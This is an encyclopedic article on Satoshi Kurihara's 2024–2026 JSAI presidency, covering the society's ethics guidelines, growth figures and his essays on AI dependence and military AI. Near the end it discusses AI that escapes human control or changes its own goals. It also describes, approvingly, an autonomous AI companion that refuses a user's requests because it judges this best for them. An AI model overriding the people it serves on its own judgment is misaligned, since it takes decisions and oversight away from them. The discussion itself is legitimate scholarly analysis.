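# Satoshi Kurihara as president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2024 to 2026

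## What was JSAI's position on AI ethics before Kurihara became president?

Satoshi Kurihara is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor at Keio University. He was the 20th president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's learned society for AI research, from 28 June 2024 until mid-2026, when Yoichi Motomura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology succeeded him. JSAI was founded in 1986. It holds an annual national conference, publishes a magazine and a journal, and has more than twenty special interest groups. In spring 2023 it had 4,625 regular members, 702 student members and 291 supporting companies, according to its general meeting papers, *2023 年定時社員総会(第 38 回)* (2023). Of the 3,033 people who took part in the 2022 conference in Kyoto, 1,619 were not members.

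Kurihara was active in JSAI well before he led it. In 2017, while at the University of Electro-Communications, he sat on a panel about AI ethics at the national conference. In 2022, by then at Keio, he helped to organise a conference session on a new definition of "information" for a society where people and AI live together, published a commentary on AI ethics, and shared a JSAI prize for a paper on predicting infections in real time. The paper combined a simulation of many interacting agents with an analysis of the mood of social media posts.

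Before Kurihara became president, JSAI had set out its views on ethics in two texts. The Ethical Guidelines, from February 2017, are a nine-article code for members. A message from April 2023 covers large generative models, which produce text, images or other content after training on large collections of data.

### What a JSAI president can decide

JSAI presidents serve for about two years. According to JSAI's list of past presidents, none of the nineteen before Kurihara stayed more than two weeks beyond that. The general meeting makes the largest decisions. In June 2023 its agenda included the accounts, the business plan, the budget, a change to the articles of incorporation and the choice of directors and auditors. A board of directors decides much of the rest, such as the society's 2022 awards, which it settled at its 389th meeting. Committees run the conference, the seminars and the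 publications. A president who wants a new policy therefore needs the board's support, and also the general meeting's if the policy requires money or a change of rules. In his inaugural address, Motomura credited the society's newer ventures, including a youth membership and a newspaper series for children, to the responsible directors, the committee members and the office staff.

The closing lines of the Ethical Guidelines provide for a committee to meet when the text needs interpretation or review, and the board has to approve the result. A president therefore cannot change the society's ethical position by giving a speech. In inaugural addresses and interviews, presidents use "I" and set out their own hopes for the society, which the board has not necessarily agreed to.

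### The Ethics Committee and its draft code

By 2016 JSAI had a nine-member Ethics Committee. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who chaired it in 2017, introduced the committee in a short set of JSAI slides, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"). The other AI researchers on it were Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda and Hiromitsu Hattori. Nishida and Hori had both been presidents of JSAI. The four members from outside AI research were Arisa Ema, who works on the relations between technology and society, Makoto Shiono of the consulting firm Industrial Growth Platform, the science fiction and fantasy novelist Satoshi Hase, and the science writer Katsue Nagakura.

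The committee's stated mission was to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society and discuss them in public. Matsuo's slides also describe a more defensive motive. Japan was in the middle of an AI boom, but nobody agreed on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and forecasts of technical progress differed widely. The committee feared that somebody outside the field would carelessly issue something like "three principles of AI", a phrase that recalls Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Such principles could easily be used for politics or marketing.

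Although the committee distrusted quick rules, it drew up a "code of ethics for researchers" and put it forward as one concrete proposal for others to accept or reject. It did so because, according to the slides, researchers who wanted a careful debate also needed enough of a public voice to be heard in it. This argument involves some professional self-interest, since it implies that AI researchers should act first. The committee also included a novelist and a science writer, which partly answers that objection.

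JSAI published the finished text in February 2017. Between the draft and the final version, the title changed from a *kōryō* (a code or platform) for researchers to a *shishin* (a set of guidelines) for the society's members. *Shishin* is the milder term, and it suits a text that leaves much to individual judgment.

Public discussion continued after publication. On the evening of 24 May 2017, the committee held an open debate at the national conference in Nagoya, where about half of the audience were not JSAI members. JSAI's *【開催報告(詳細版)】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論:人工知能学会 倫理委員会」(2017/5/24)* (2017) describes the debate. Ema opened by comparing the Ethical Guidelines with other documents from the previous six months. The engineers' association IEEE had published the 138-page first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published the 23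 Asilomar AI Principles. In Japan, the Cabinet Office had issued a report that responded largely to public anxiety about AI, and the communications ministry was discussing guidelines for developers.

Ema sorted these texts using three categories adapted from neuroethics. Research ethics covers misconduct and social responsibility, and applies to every science. "AI ethics" is about how people should develop and govern AI and what it does to society. "Ethical AI" means machines that themselves behave morally. Ema placed JSAI's Ethical Guidelines mainly under research ethics, as basic norms of conduct for academics and engineers. The IEEE and Future of Life Institute documents covered AI ethics more broadly. The JSAI text is so short because its drafters were writing for a profession and left the regulation of an industry to others.

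It is uncertain whether Kurihara was a member of the Ethics Committee in these years. His name is not on the 2016 list. In May 2017 he was one of ten panellists, seven of whom were on that list, as were the two moderators, Ema and Nagakura. The only panellist JSAI's account describes as a guest is Danit Gal, from the IEEE initiative. Kurihara may have joined the committee by then, or the organisers may have invited him to speak. His seat on the panel does not show that he helped to write the Ethical Guidelines.

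### What the Ethical Guidelines require of members

The preamble to JSAI's Ethical Guidelines (*人工知能学会 倫理指針*) says that AI research aims to create AI that has human-like intelligence and that learns and acts autonomously. According to the preamble, such AI could make people's lives much richer, but misuse could damage the public interest. It defines AI researchers as everyone who works on the research, design, development, operation or teaching of AI. It says they must make every effort to ensure that AI benefits society, act according to their own conscience, and listen to the rest of society.

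Under the first article, which is the most general, members are to contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights and dignity, and respect cultural diversity. They should also try to remove threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI.

Articles 2 to 4 concern harm to other people. Members must respect the law, intellectual property, contracts and agreements. They must not damage other people's information or property, or use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly. They must handle personal data lawfully. They should take care not to discriminate when developing AI, recognise that it can create inequality, and work for equal access to it. The ban on intentional harm is broad enough to apply to weapons, but the text does not mention them, even though autonomous weapons were already a main concern of the Future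 of Life Institute.

Articles 5 and 6 cover the AI that members build and their claims about it. Members should keep safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality in mind, and give users suitable information and warnings. They must not make false or vague claims, and they must explain their systems' technical limits and problems honestly. This also forbids overselling, which made it a pointed requirement for a field in the middle of a boom.

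Article 7 is the most demanding. Members must examine the consequences of the AI they have developed and warn society of potential dangers. They should recognise that others may use their research to cause harm, and take steps to prevent it. They should also try to ensure that people who discover or report misuse do not suffer for it, in effect a whistleblower clause. Under Article 8, members are to improve public understanding of AI, learn from the variety of views in society, keep up their skills and help others who want to do the same.

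The Ethical Guidelines set no penalty for a breach, and they create no procedure for complaints or body to hear them. According to the preamble, members "endeavour" to act with the guidelines as their guide. Several articles have firmer wording, such as "must" for the warning about dangers and "duty" for personal data. JSAI can expel members, and the agenda of its 2023 general meeting included a vote on expelling individual members, without giving the ground, but nothing in the guidelines connects a breach with expulsion. In practice, the code depends on reputation and on members' consciences. It also does not bind companies or developers who never joined the society, although these build a large part of the AI that the public uses.

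### Article 9: ethics for the AI itself

Articles 1 to 8 of the Ethical Guidelines set out what JSAI members should do. Article 9, the last, is headed "request for AI to comply with ethics". It requires AI to be able to follow the Guidelines as JSAI members do in order to become a member of society, or something equivalent to one.

Read literally, the article states one necessary condition for AI to become a member of society, and that condition concerns what the AI is able to do. There could be other conditions. The article does not predict that AI will become a member of society or promise it rights if it does.

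Even so, readers can understand it in two ways. A cautious reader can take it as an indirect instruction to engineers that any system meant to act among people should respect privacy, treat people fairly and do no harm. On this view, "member of society" is a figure of speech for a machine with a social role, such as a care robot. A bolder reader can take it as a condition for joining society, which implies that an artificial being could one day meet it. The preamble gives the bolder reading some support, because researchers who aim to build human-like, autonomous AI have a reason to ask on what terms people should live with it. The phrase "or something equivalent" fits both readings, because it allows the drafters to discuss the social standing of machines without deciding whether a machine could be a person.

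Both readings have problems. Most of the duties in Articles 1 to 8 are professional ones, and it is much harder to say how a robot would protect whistleblowers or explain the limits of its research than how it would respect privacy. The duties would fit an AI that does AI research rather well, but the article is not restricted to that case. It is also unclear who would decide whether an AI has met the condition, or how. The standard is peculiar too, because human members only have to endeavour to follow the Ethical Guidelines, while AI must be able to follow them "equally". The bar for a machine could therefore be as low as the human one or higher.

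Articles 5 and 7 make members responsible for the safety and the consequences of what they build, and Article 9 contains no exception to either. This is a good answer to the more practical worry that developers could use a rule addressed to machines to blame the AI when it behaves badly.

The committee knew that Article 9 stood out. In Nagoya, Ema called it the distinctive feature of the Ethical Guidelines and left the explanation to Matsuo, who spoke next. Ema describes trying to build "ethical AI" as a way of asking again what rights and autonomy are and how people and machines are related, which suggests what the article was for. Article 9 is the only part of JSAI's text that moves from research ethics to those questions. Nobody could apply it as written, so it works better as a way to start that discussion than as a rule.

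### The 2023 message on generative AI

Over the following years the Ethics Committee organised discussions and gave prizes for work on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of AI. In 2022 Takeda and Ema ran a symposium on AI creativity and copyright at the national conference. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, learned societies came under pressure to take a position. JSAI did so on 25 April 2023, under its 19th president, Shusaku Tsumoto. The notice on the Ethics Committee's website is titled "Message as JSAI on large generative models", which marks the text as the society's own position. Kurihara was not yet president, and there is no firm evidence that he was on the committee at the time.

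The message was permissive about scientific writing. The philosopher Makoto Kureha quoted two sentences from the message in *背景説明* ("Background"), a conference talk in December 2023. In the first, JSAI took it for granted that the core of a paper must rest on the researcher's creative work, whether or not the author used a large generative model. In the second, it said that researchers should be encouraged to actively use such models to support their creative activity.

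This position was friendlier to generative AI than the policies of some leading journals at the time. Kureha reported that *Nature* allowed authors to use generative AI if they disclosed it, while *Science* treated its use as misconduct until it relaxed the policy in November 2023. JSAI's message sensibly focuses on who did the thinking, but it does not define where the core of a paper begins. This leaves it unclear whether a model that suggests a hypothesis is supporting creative work or doing it. Kureha had a related concern from earlier work with Minao Kukita that automation could estrange science from its purposes, for example by producing results that people cannot understand or no longer try to understand.

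The principle also did not quickly lead to clear rules for authors. In July 2023, *IEEEほかの投稿・著作ガイドラインにおける生成AIの扱い* by Hironori Washizaki (2023) compared how publishers and societies handled generative AI. Its table has question marks for JSAI under generated text, generated images and disclosure. IEEE, the computing society ACM and the American AI association AAAI all permitted generated text by then. For JSAI, Washizaki recorded only that authors must have contributed and must bear responsibility, which implies that an AI cannot be an author. The two other Japanese societies in the table had the same gaps on text and images.

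One of those two was the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE). Six weeks after JSAI's message, IEICE's president, Katsuhiko Kawazoe (2023), addressed in *President's statement* whether research on generative AI should continue, a question that JSAI's remarks on paper-writing leave aside. Kawazoe thought it "not desirable to unthinkingly stop" such research and innovation. He said engineers should continue while anticipating the consequences and following the consensus of society, and should check training data carefully for legal and ethical problems. He considered the use of trained models and their output a matter for social and policy discussion, and said IEICE would offer its technical expertise where generative AI caused ethical, legal or social trouble.

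Both societies favoured the technology and neither proposed limiting it, but they saw the researcher's role differently. Kawazoe separated technical work, which belongs to engineers, from decisions about use, on which IEICE would "ultimately follow the conclusions" of others. JSAI's Ethical Guidelines give researchers a more active role by requiring members to warn of dangers and help prevent misuse, whether or not society has reached a consensus. Kawazoe was more specific about training data. The closest provision in the Ethical Guidelines is a general duty to respect intellectual property, which JSAI wrote before copying text and images to train generative models became a public dispute.

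IEICE's president signed its statement, whereas JSAI issued its message in the name of the society, through the Ethics Committee's website. As of June 2026, the site's news list showed no further statement of the society's position until the recommendations for JSAI's 40th anniversary, at the very end of Kurihara's term.

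## What did JSAI say and do under Kurihara?

JSAI issued its main statement under Kurihara in the last weeks of his presidency. *人工知能学会設立40周年にあたっての提言* ("Recommendations on the 40th anniversary of the founding of JSAI") appeared on the Ethics Committee's website on 13 June 2026. Before that, JSAI had addressed AI's effects on society mainly through an award and discussions at its meetings. It also grew quickly and expanded its programmes for young people and companies.

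### The 40th-anniversary recommendations

In its news list, the Ethics Committee of JSAI (人工知能学会) gives the title and date of the recommendations, but no signatories, addressees or summary. The entry therefore does not show whether the board approved the text, or whether the recommendations change the 2017 Ethical Guidelines or go beyond the 2023 message on generative AI.

The title's word for "recommendations", *teigen*, normally means a proposal for somebody else to act on. The Ethical Guidelines covered the conduct of JSAI's own members, so the new title suggests a wider readership, perhaps including the government. The 2026 title also mentions the society's anniversary without identifying who is making the recommendations, whereas the title of the 2023 message stated that it came from JSAI as a society.

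The anniversary explains the timing of the recommendations. JSAI held its 40th national conference at G Messe Gunma from 8 to 12 June 2026, as announced in *2026年度 人工知能学会全国大会(第40回)* (2025). JSAI's programme entry *40th Anniversary ceremony (video streaming)* (2026) lists the ceremony for the afternoon of 10 June. The recommendations appeared on 13 June, the day after the conference ended.

JSAI had long been preparing for the anniversary. In its business report for the year to March 2025, JSAI (2025) listed a 40th-anniversary task force dated 23 July 2024, less than four weeks after Kurihara took office. It is unclear whether this task force worked on the recommendations. They appeared just over two weeks before the general meeting of 29 June 2026, so any work to carry them out fell largely to Kurihara's successor.

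### National AI policy

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists and advises the government, issued recommendations on generative AI on 27 February 2025, more than fifteen months before JSAI's anniversary text. Their title, translated as "Towards a society that accepts and makes use of generative AI", is included in 日本学術会議's *第 26 期で発出された提言、見解の一覧*, the council's list of its recent recommendations and opinions. The title presents wider use across society as a goal. JSAI's 2023 message similarly encouraged researchers to use generative models in their creative work, though the quoted parts were about writing papers.

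Three months earlier, on 28 November 2024, the council had also made recommendations for Japan's seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, the government's main plan for research policy.

In 2025 Japan also passed its AI Promotion Act. The Ethics Committee's news list does not mention the act, either as a bill or after it passed, though JSAI's board or individual members could have commented elsewhere.

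The society had another way to take part in policy, through international AI standards. Both of its annual reports from Kurihara's term list activity connected with SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes those standards.

### The Ethics Committee's award and discussions

The Ethics Committee's news list has only four entries from Kurihara's term: the recommendations, two items about the committee's AI ELSI Award, and an announcement of a discussion session. The earliest entry dates from January 2025, six months into his presidency.

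The award predated Kurihara's presidency. In announcing the first winners, 人工知能学会 (2019) argued that AI would affect society broadly and people's lives directly, because it is a general-purpose technology and close to human beings. The society wanted the award, unlike the usual academic prize, to recognise work outside universities too, so the first jury included specialists in media art, communications policy and the relations between science and society, as well as AI researchers. The award had two categories, Perspective and Practice.

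The committee invited applications for the third award in January 2025 and added a Special Category. One winner in that category was a project by Kaira Sekiguchi, Yukio Ohsawa and Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo. The university describes the project in detail (*Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor Koichi Hori*, 2025). JSAI's business report for the year to March 2026 also lists a project called Dialogue for Desirable AI and an activity involving IBM among the winners (JSAI, 2026).

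The Tokyo group built software that helps people consider ethics while designing. Its main tool, Dfrome, is for designers of AI products and services, data, and social systems such as communities and institutions. It is meant to promote good effects as well as prevent harm. When the group applied for the award, Dfrome had more than 800 users, who had made about 1,500 "design trees" with it. These figures don't measure whether the users' products became more ethical as a result.

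A second tool, HieNaR, deals with generative AI more directly. It helps users trace a model's output back to the assumptions and worldview behind it. According to the university, this prevents people from depending too much on AI. The group also proposed a cycle of "using ethical AI to design ethical AI", in which people examine the ethical system that an AI relies on as it develops itself. This addresses a similar concern to Article 9 of the Ethical Guidelines, under which AI itself should be able to follow ethical rules. The Tokyo group's approach is more practical because it gives designers something to do at each stage.

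In its award rationale, JSAI praised the group for "practical approaches to solving problems through engineering tools". The choice fits a society of engineers, but it also honoured Hori, a former JSAI president.

The University of Tokyo says that the group received the ELSI award on 29 May 2025, during that year's national conference, but the Ethics Committee's website dates its report on the selection 29 May 2026. The 2025 date for the ceremony is almost certainly right, because JSAI's board had the award on its agenda for 20 May 2025. The committee either posted its report a year late or entered the wrong year.

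The committee also organised a session at the 2025 national conference, "Envisioning a Human–AI Symbiotic Society in 2050". The contents page of JSAI's *[Journal]Artificial Intelligence Vol.40 No.6 (Nov. 2025)* (2025) lists a two-page report on the session by Kurihara, Hideaki Takeda and Hiroshi Nakagawa. Kurihara was therefore directly involved in the committee's public work, although discussing life in 2050 does not commit the society to a policy.

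On 30 November 2025 the committee announced another session, this time at the joint meeting of JSAI's special interest groups, which began the next day. The meeting also included an event on diversity, equity and inclusion.

### AI safety as a research topic

The 2025 conference also included a session called "Toward Hopeful Futures: AGI Safety and Alignment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can, and alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Hiroshi Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi wrote the session report for the society's magazine.

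Members were interested in AGI. JSAI's special interest group on AGI drew 140 people at the joint meeting in December 2024 and 177 a year later, more than any other group at either meeting. The group covers AGI in general, so these figures do not show how many people came because they were interested in safety.

### Growth in members and attendance

JSAI's national conference grew by 30%, from 3,803 participants in 2024 to 4,940 in 2025. It had grown by less than 7% the year before. The number of presentations rose from 946 to 1,186. The 2024 conference took place a month before Kurihara became president, so the 2025 conference was the first of his term. Large language models, the generative AI systems behind chatbots, were by then an ordinary research subject at the conference. One of the award-winning papers used them to write tests for web applications.

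The joint meeting of special interest groups grew too, from 1,005 participants in December 2024 to 1,372 in December 2025. The 2025 meeting lasted three days instead of two, and 18 groups took part, up from 16.

JSAI's annual reports give these membership figures for the end of March each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular members | 4,594 | 4,779 | 5,122 |
| Student members | 722 | 823 | 956 |
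| Supporting companies and organisations | 294 | 292 | 298 |

Student membership rose by 32% over the two years. Regular membership rose by 11%, after falling slightly between spring 2023 and March 2024. The number of supporting companies and organisations hardly changed, even though Japanese businesses were adopting generative AI. The society's cash and deposits rose from 317 million yen in March 2024 to 376 million yen in March 2026.

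### Outreach to young people and companies

Under Article 8 of the Ethical Guidelines, members should improve public understanding of AI. Much of JSAI's outreach under Kurihara was for children and young people. JSAI and the news agency Kyodo News produced a monthly series on AI for children, which ran in local newspapers across Japan. The series was in its second year by mid-2026, and its QR codes linked to explanations on JSAI's website. JSAI also created a Junior/Youth membership and published videos on YouTube. At the 2025 conference, Chihiro Ono and Yoichi Motomura, the next president, ran a session on what the society should do for young people.

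JSAI brought its contests together as the Japan AI Cup. It held two one-day editions in autumn 2025 and another event in March 2026. It also ran seminars for adults with a technical interest, which drew 243 to 323 people each in 2025. One covered vision-language-action models, which let a robot turn images and spoken or written instructions into movement.

By contrast, attendance at SIAI, the society's forum for industry and academia, fell from 129 in Tokyo in September 2024 to 97 in Osaka a year later. The change of city may explain some of the fall. The forum predates Kurihara's presidency, since the Tokyo event was its sixth.

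## What did Kurihara himself tell members and the public?

Kurihara did not always speak as JSAI's president during his term. He gave his titles as Keio professor and JSAI president in an essay for the communications ministry's research journal, and a magazine introduced him with both titles in a late 2024 interview. In spring 2026, he signed a note on a new book and an essay on national security only as a Keio professor.

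JSAI's website carries only the current president's inaugural address, now Motomura's. The society's magazine gives some idea of what Kurihara told members. The contents page of JSAI's *[Journal]Artificial Intelligence Vol.39 No.6 (Nov. 2024)* (2024) lists his one-page comment on the Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry, which AI researchers had just won, and an introduction, written with Tomohisa Yamashita, to a set of articles on agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The same issue reported on the 2024 national conference, held a month before he took office. He had helped run two sessions there on how people and AI could live together and one on AI and national security, and he returned to both subjects throughout his term.

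### AI as a partner for creative work

Kurihara set out his priorities in the essay he signed as president, *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social change brought about by the coexistence of people and AI"). He argues that Japan has few resources and its productivity is slipping, so its only way forward is to innovate more. He says it should therefore promote AI for creative work, because efficiency alone creates nothing new. He thinks the country is starting from a weak position because it uses generative AI less than other countries and its general level of IT skills is low. He suggests that Japanese workers may have managed so well without digital systems that they felt little need for them.

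His argument depends on the theory that neither current AI nor people can create from nothing, and that people create by combining things they already know. In his view, the greatest discoveries happen when a failure or an accident brings in knowledge that nobody was looking for. Brainstorming with colleagues seldom does this, because colleagues can mostly guess what the others will say. A large language model holds far more knowledge than any one person, so it can supply the unexpected element, as long as the user asks in a way that draws out surprising answers.

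Kurihara's evidence comes from TEZUKA2020, a project in which professional creators used AI to make a new manga, *Paidon*. His team's software generated plot outlines and characters' faces. The researchers liked the coherent outlines, but the creators immediately rejected them as dull or unoriginal. The creators preferred an outline that the researchers considered nonsense, and it became the basis of the finished story. Kurihara concluded that skilled creators can connect ideas that look too far apart to everyone else. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates his main point that the value of AI's suggestions depends on the person who receives them.

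He calls this skill the "ability to connect", and he worries that it is declining, especially among the young. In his view children develop it by playing outside with all five senses, dealing with people they don't like, and reading long texts. He therefore warns that too much teaching on computers in primary school may do more harm than good. The society was expanding its own programmes for children at the time.

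### What generative AI cannot do

In 2024 Kadokawa published a book by Kurihara whose title translates roughly as "What AI Cannot Do". It covers the limits of current AI and the possibilities of the next generation, according to *Japan will be a grand testing ground*, FRIDAY DIGITAL's late 2024 interview with him. Kurihara said in the interview that AI could answer people's questions, but that only humans could make discoveries and inventions. He described AI as a tool that could not make its own decisions or act on them. He also said that judges might as well be AI if they only had to apply past precedents.

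The interview's English version is unreliable. In one passage, Kurihara appears to say that the convenience of ChatGPT will make more people think for themselves. He almost certainly said the opposite, since he was explaining how AI would widen the gap between people and then recommended novels and philosophy as exercise for the brain. He also advised readers to treat ChatGPT as one member of a brainstorming group, arguing that anyone who uses it alone will get nothing beyond their own level.

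In the ministry essay, Kurihara described the limits in more technical terms. He found it astonishing that the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, achieved so much just by learning how words follow one another, but he thought that advanced logical and mathematical reasoning was difficult for a Transformer by itself. ChatGPT could deliberate only over knowledge it had already learned, whereas people constantly take in new information through their senses and change course when something unexpected happens. People can also imagine what another person is thinking, including what that person thinks of them. Kurihara warned that fluent conversation makes users overestimate how much of this a chatbot can do.

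The claim about discovery is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is a discovery by any ordinary standard, and it took the kind of reasoning that Kurihara considered difficult. But humans had posed the problem, so the proof does not refute his narrower remark that AI answers the questions people give it.

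His description of AI as a passive tool is also out of date. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. These agents choose their own steps towards a goal, which is most of what Kurihara means by autonomy.

His forecasts have held up better than his descriptions. In the ministry essay he expected AI to overtake people in creative work sooner or later, and thought it quite likely that AI would make a Nobel-class discovery by 2050. He also expected autonomous AI before long, because developers were already turning language models into agents. The phrase "AI cannot do it" in the book's title doesn't convey these expectations.

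### How tools that help people think could weaken thinking

By 2026 Kurihara was writing less about AI's limits and more about its effects on the people who use it. Kurihara (2026) wrote in *AI Ethics*, a note on a book of the same title that he had edited, that AI had surpassed human abilities in supporting advanced thought. He saw a new problem as a result, because people who rely on AI too much lose some of their ability to think. He wrote that Japan had an accelerator for using AI but hardly discussed the brakes that education needed. He had not heard any politician speak about the importance of education in the past year or two, and wondered whether the subject won no votes. The book has twelve contributors from different fields, and he described it as a collection of problems for readers to complete with their own thoughts.

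He developed the argument in *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* ("Thoughts on how AI changes people, and on national security"), an essay in the May 2026 issue of *CISTEC Journal*, a Japanese periodical on security and export controls. The essay begins by describing wars, global warming and social media that spread falsehoods. Kurihara writes that social media are supposed to bring young people into politics during elections, but instead produce crowds that act without much individual thought. He compares Japan to the mud boat in a folk tale, which dissolves under its passenger. He writes that a small group of people will use AI well and create a great deal of value, while most others will become dependent on it to some degree, as many already are on smartphones.

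His reason is that technology exists mainly to save effort and has always weakened the abilities it replaces. Cars weaken people's legs, calculators weaken their arithmetic, and software that converts typed sounds into Chinese characters weakens their handwriting. People accepted these losses because a person with a tool could do more in total than a person without one, and civilisation advanced as a result.

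Kurihara thinks language models are different because of what they replace. When ChatGPT appeared, offices first used it to summarise long documents and write up the minutes of meetings. People find these jobs tedious, but the jobs require demanding thought, because people have to understand a long text and work out what different opinions have in common. If they hand the work to AI, they save a great deal of time but lose practice at thinking. As their abilities decline, they have to use AI more, which weakens their abilities further, and Kurihara considers it self-evident that they will end up leaving everything to it.

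Kurihara's argument combines two claims, and the second does not follow from the first. The first is that people get worse at summarising if they stop doing it. This may well be true, but to show it, researchers would have to compare how well people work without AI after some have used it for a while and others have not. The second is that weaker skills then push people to use AI even more, creating a spiral. Testing this would take a longer study that followed both skill and use over time. Kurihara's own examples give mixed support. Calculators did weaken mental arithmetic, but most people who rely on them have not handed over the rest of their thinking. He could reply that arithmetic is a narrow skill, whereas people need reading and judgment for almost everything, including checking what AI produces. This is the best reason to take the spiral seriously, but it doesn't show how fast the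 spiral would run or whether schools and employers could stop it.

Kurihara also leaves a tension unresolved in the essay, because he warns that summarising is thinking but praises AI for doing it. He observes that reading is the slowest part of working with reports and that a good summary lets people concentrate on the decision. He expects the ability to understand, evaluate and use AI's results to matter more than ever. Yet people learn to evaluate a summary partly by reading the kind of document it condenses. His advice works for experienced staff who have already done years of such reading, but it is much harder for new employees to apply because they would have to learn to judge summaries without that practice.

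Kurihara does not want people to give up AI. He says "yes" loudly when asked whether generative AI can lift Japan's economy, but expects only a short-term gain if companies use it just to save time, because the gains end once they have removed all the waste. In his view, the benefit then depends on how people use the hours they save, and his example is creative work. A writer who sends a draft to colleagues may wait days for comments, and by then the idea has faded. ChatGPT replies while the story is still vivid in the writer's mind, and creators have told him that this changes how they think.

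### From dependence to national security

Kurihara connects office work to war through Lavender, a system that Israeli military intelligence developed to select targets in Gaza. In his account, it analysed data on tens of thousands of residents and listed those with a high probability of belonging to Hamas or other armed groups. At first people checked each name, but the lists were enormous and seemed accurate enough, so operators came to depend on the system and began to skip the checks. Critics have suggested that this increased civilian deaths from mistaken strikes on residential areas.

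The example shows how quickly human control can become a formality, but it is weaker evidence that AI erodes skill. An operator who skips a check because of time pressure, orders or misplaced confidence may still be able to do it. Armed forces could correct that kind of dependence by requiring the checks and allowing enough time for them, but a rule would not be enough if operators had lost the ability to judge a target.

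In a 2025 talk to Japan's academic society for security trade, Kurihara had explained why he expects military users to give up such checks. He listed his affiliations as Keio and OMRON SINIC X, a corporate research company. His slides, *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* ("AI robots that cross the boundary between science fiction and reality"), start from the ideal that people should settle conflicts by talking. He considers this unrealistic because he expects other countries to use the technology and Japan to end up having to do the same. AI already recognises objects faster and more accurately than people, and he expects it to surpass them in analysis and judgment, although he lists false outputs and malicious instructions as current problems.

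Kurihara then argues that if one side lets AI decide, the other has to respond instantly, and people are slower and make more mistakes. Strict rules of operation would keep the AI predictable but make it less adaptable, and the more adaptable side has the advantage in the field. Each side therefore hands over more decisions to AI, until people give only general orders and the AI fires the weapons. Kurihara insists that the AI must still explain itself to people, but he does not show how they could use an explanation in a fight too fast for them to take part in.

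He showed how far this process could go using a classification of weapons he had drawn up in 2019. He noted that by 2025 events had unfortunately followed it as expected.

| Type | How the weapon works | Kurihara's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person pulls the trigger and operates the weapon directly | Pistol |
| B | A person pulls the trigger, and much of the rest is automatic | Homing missile |
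| C | A program follows fixed steps, including the trigger | Comparable to a robot vacuum cleaner |
| C′ | A program chooses between several preset goals | Appears to have a will of its own |
| D, D′ | Several weapons of type C or C′ work together | Their interactions can produce unexpected events |
| E | The weapon decides its own actions to reach a goal it has been given | The "Terminator" of popular imagination |
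| F | Several weapons of type E work together | Beyond human control, and unrealistic |
| G | The AI generates its own goals from a more general one | A step towards superintelligence |

Kurihara worried mostly about the upper end of this scale. He asked how designers could cope with unexpected behaviour in swarms, how they could prevent an autonomous AI from changing its goal, and where an AI that learns in order to win would end up. He also asked himself what academics should do about research with both civilian and military uses. He concluded that being aware of the issue would not change anything by itself, so researchers needed to talk to the people involved.

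His argument about speed is strongest for defence against missiles or drones, where seconds matter. Lavender's operators were compiling lists of people, and nothing in Kurihara's account suggests that they had only seconds for each name. Governments can also agree to limits that none of them would accept alone. He was pessimistic about such agreements in his note on *AI Ethics*, recalling that the United Nations had been moving towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before Russia invaded Ukraine. The war then showed how effective these weapons were, and their development accelerated.

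### Can people depend on AI and still be free?

In his classification of weapons, Kurihara put AI that lives alongside people in type E, at the same level as the "Terminator". He has worked towards such AI for years. In a 2018 conference paper he named autonomy as one of the breakthroughs AI needed to coexist with society. Around 2021, in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, he reviewed fears about bias, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and looked for a way to live with AI despite them. In April 2021 he founded a research centre at Keio for what he calls "Humanity 2.0", in which people gain new abilities by living with autonomous AI. In his essay *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0*, he argued that AI based only on deep learning would always remain a tool. The centre's website, *人とAIとの共生社会実現を目指して*, describes the goal as AI with a "mind" that thinks for itself and cares about others, and calls this an absolute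 condition for AI to join human society. Article 9 of JSAI's Ethical Guidelines sets a different condition, the ability to follow ethical rules. In September 2022 Kurihara wrote a one-page commentary for members, "Can We Design the Next Phase of AI Ethics?", listed in JSAI's *[Journal]Artificial Intelligence Vol.37 No.5 (Sep. 2022)* (2022). Most ethical rules for AI are addressed to the people who make or use it as a tool, so the question fitted his expectation that AI would become more than one.

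In the FRIDAY DIGITAL interview, Kurihara predicted that Japan would become a testing ground for autonomous robots. He argued that Christian cultures see robots as tools under human command, whereas the Japanese grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon as friends. This explanation is sweeping, and affection for a cartoon robot is weak evidence that people would let a real one make decisions for them. He also thought that people would do only what they wanted to do once autonomous AI arrived. He compared this to ancient Rome, where slaves did the unwanted work and philosophy and art flourished.

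That prospect is hard to reconcile with his warning about dependence. If people lose the ability to think when they leave summaries to a chatbot, they should lose more when they leave decisions to a companion that anticipates their wishes. Kurihara's answer, most of which is in the ministry essay, depends on what people trust the AI to do. They trust a tool to be accurate, but they would trust an autonomous AI to act in their interest, even when it refused a request. He gives the example of a child who wants juice on a hot day. A tool would fetch the juice, while a parent concerned for the child's health may decline. Designers could in principle build a companion that would similarly refuse to do its user's thinking. Kurihara also says that the aim is not an easy life, since people need hardship and obstacles to have any reason to move forward.

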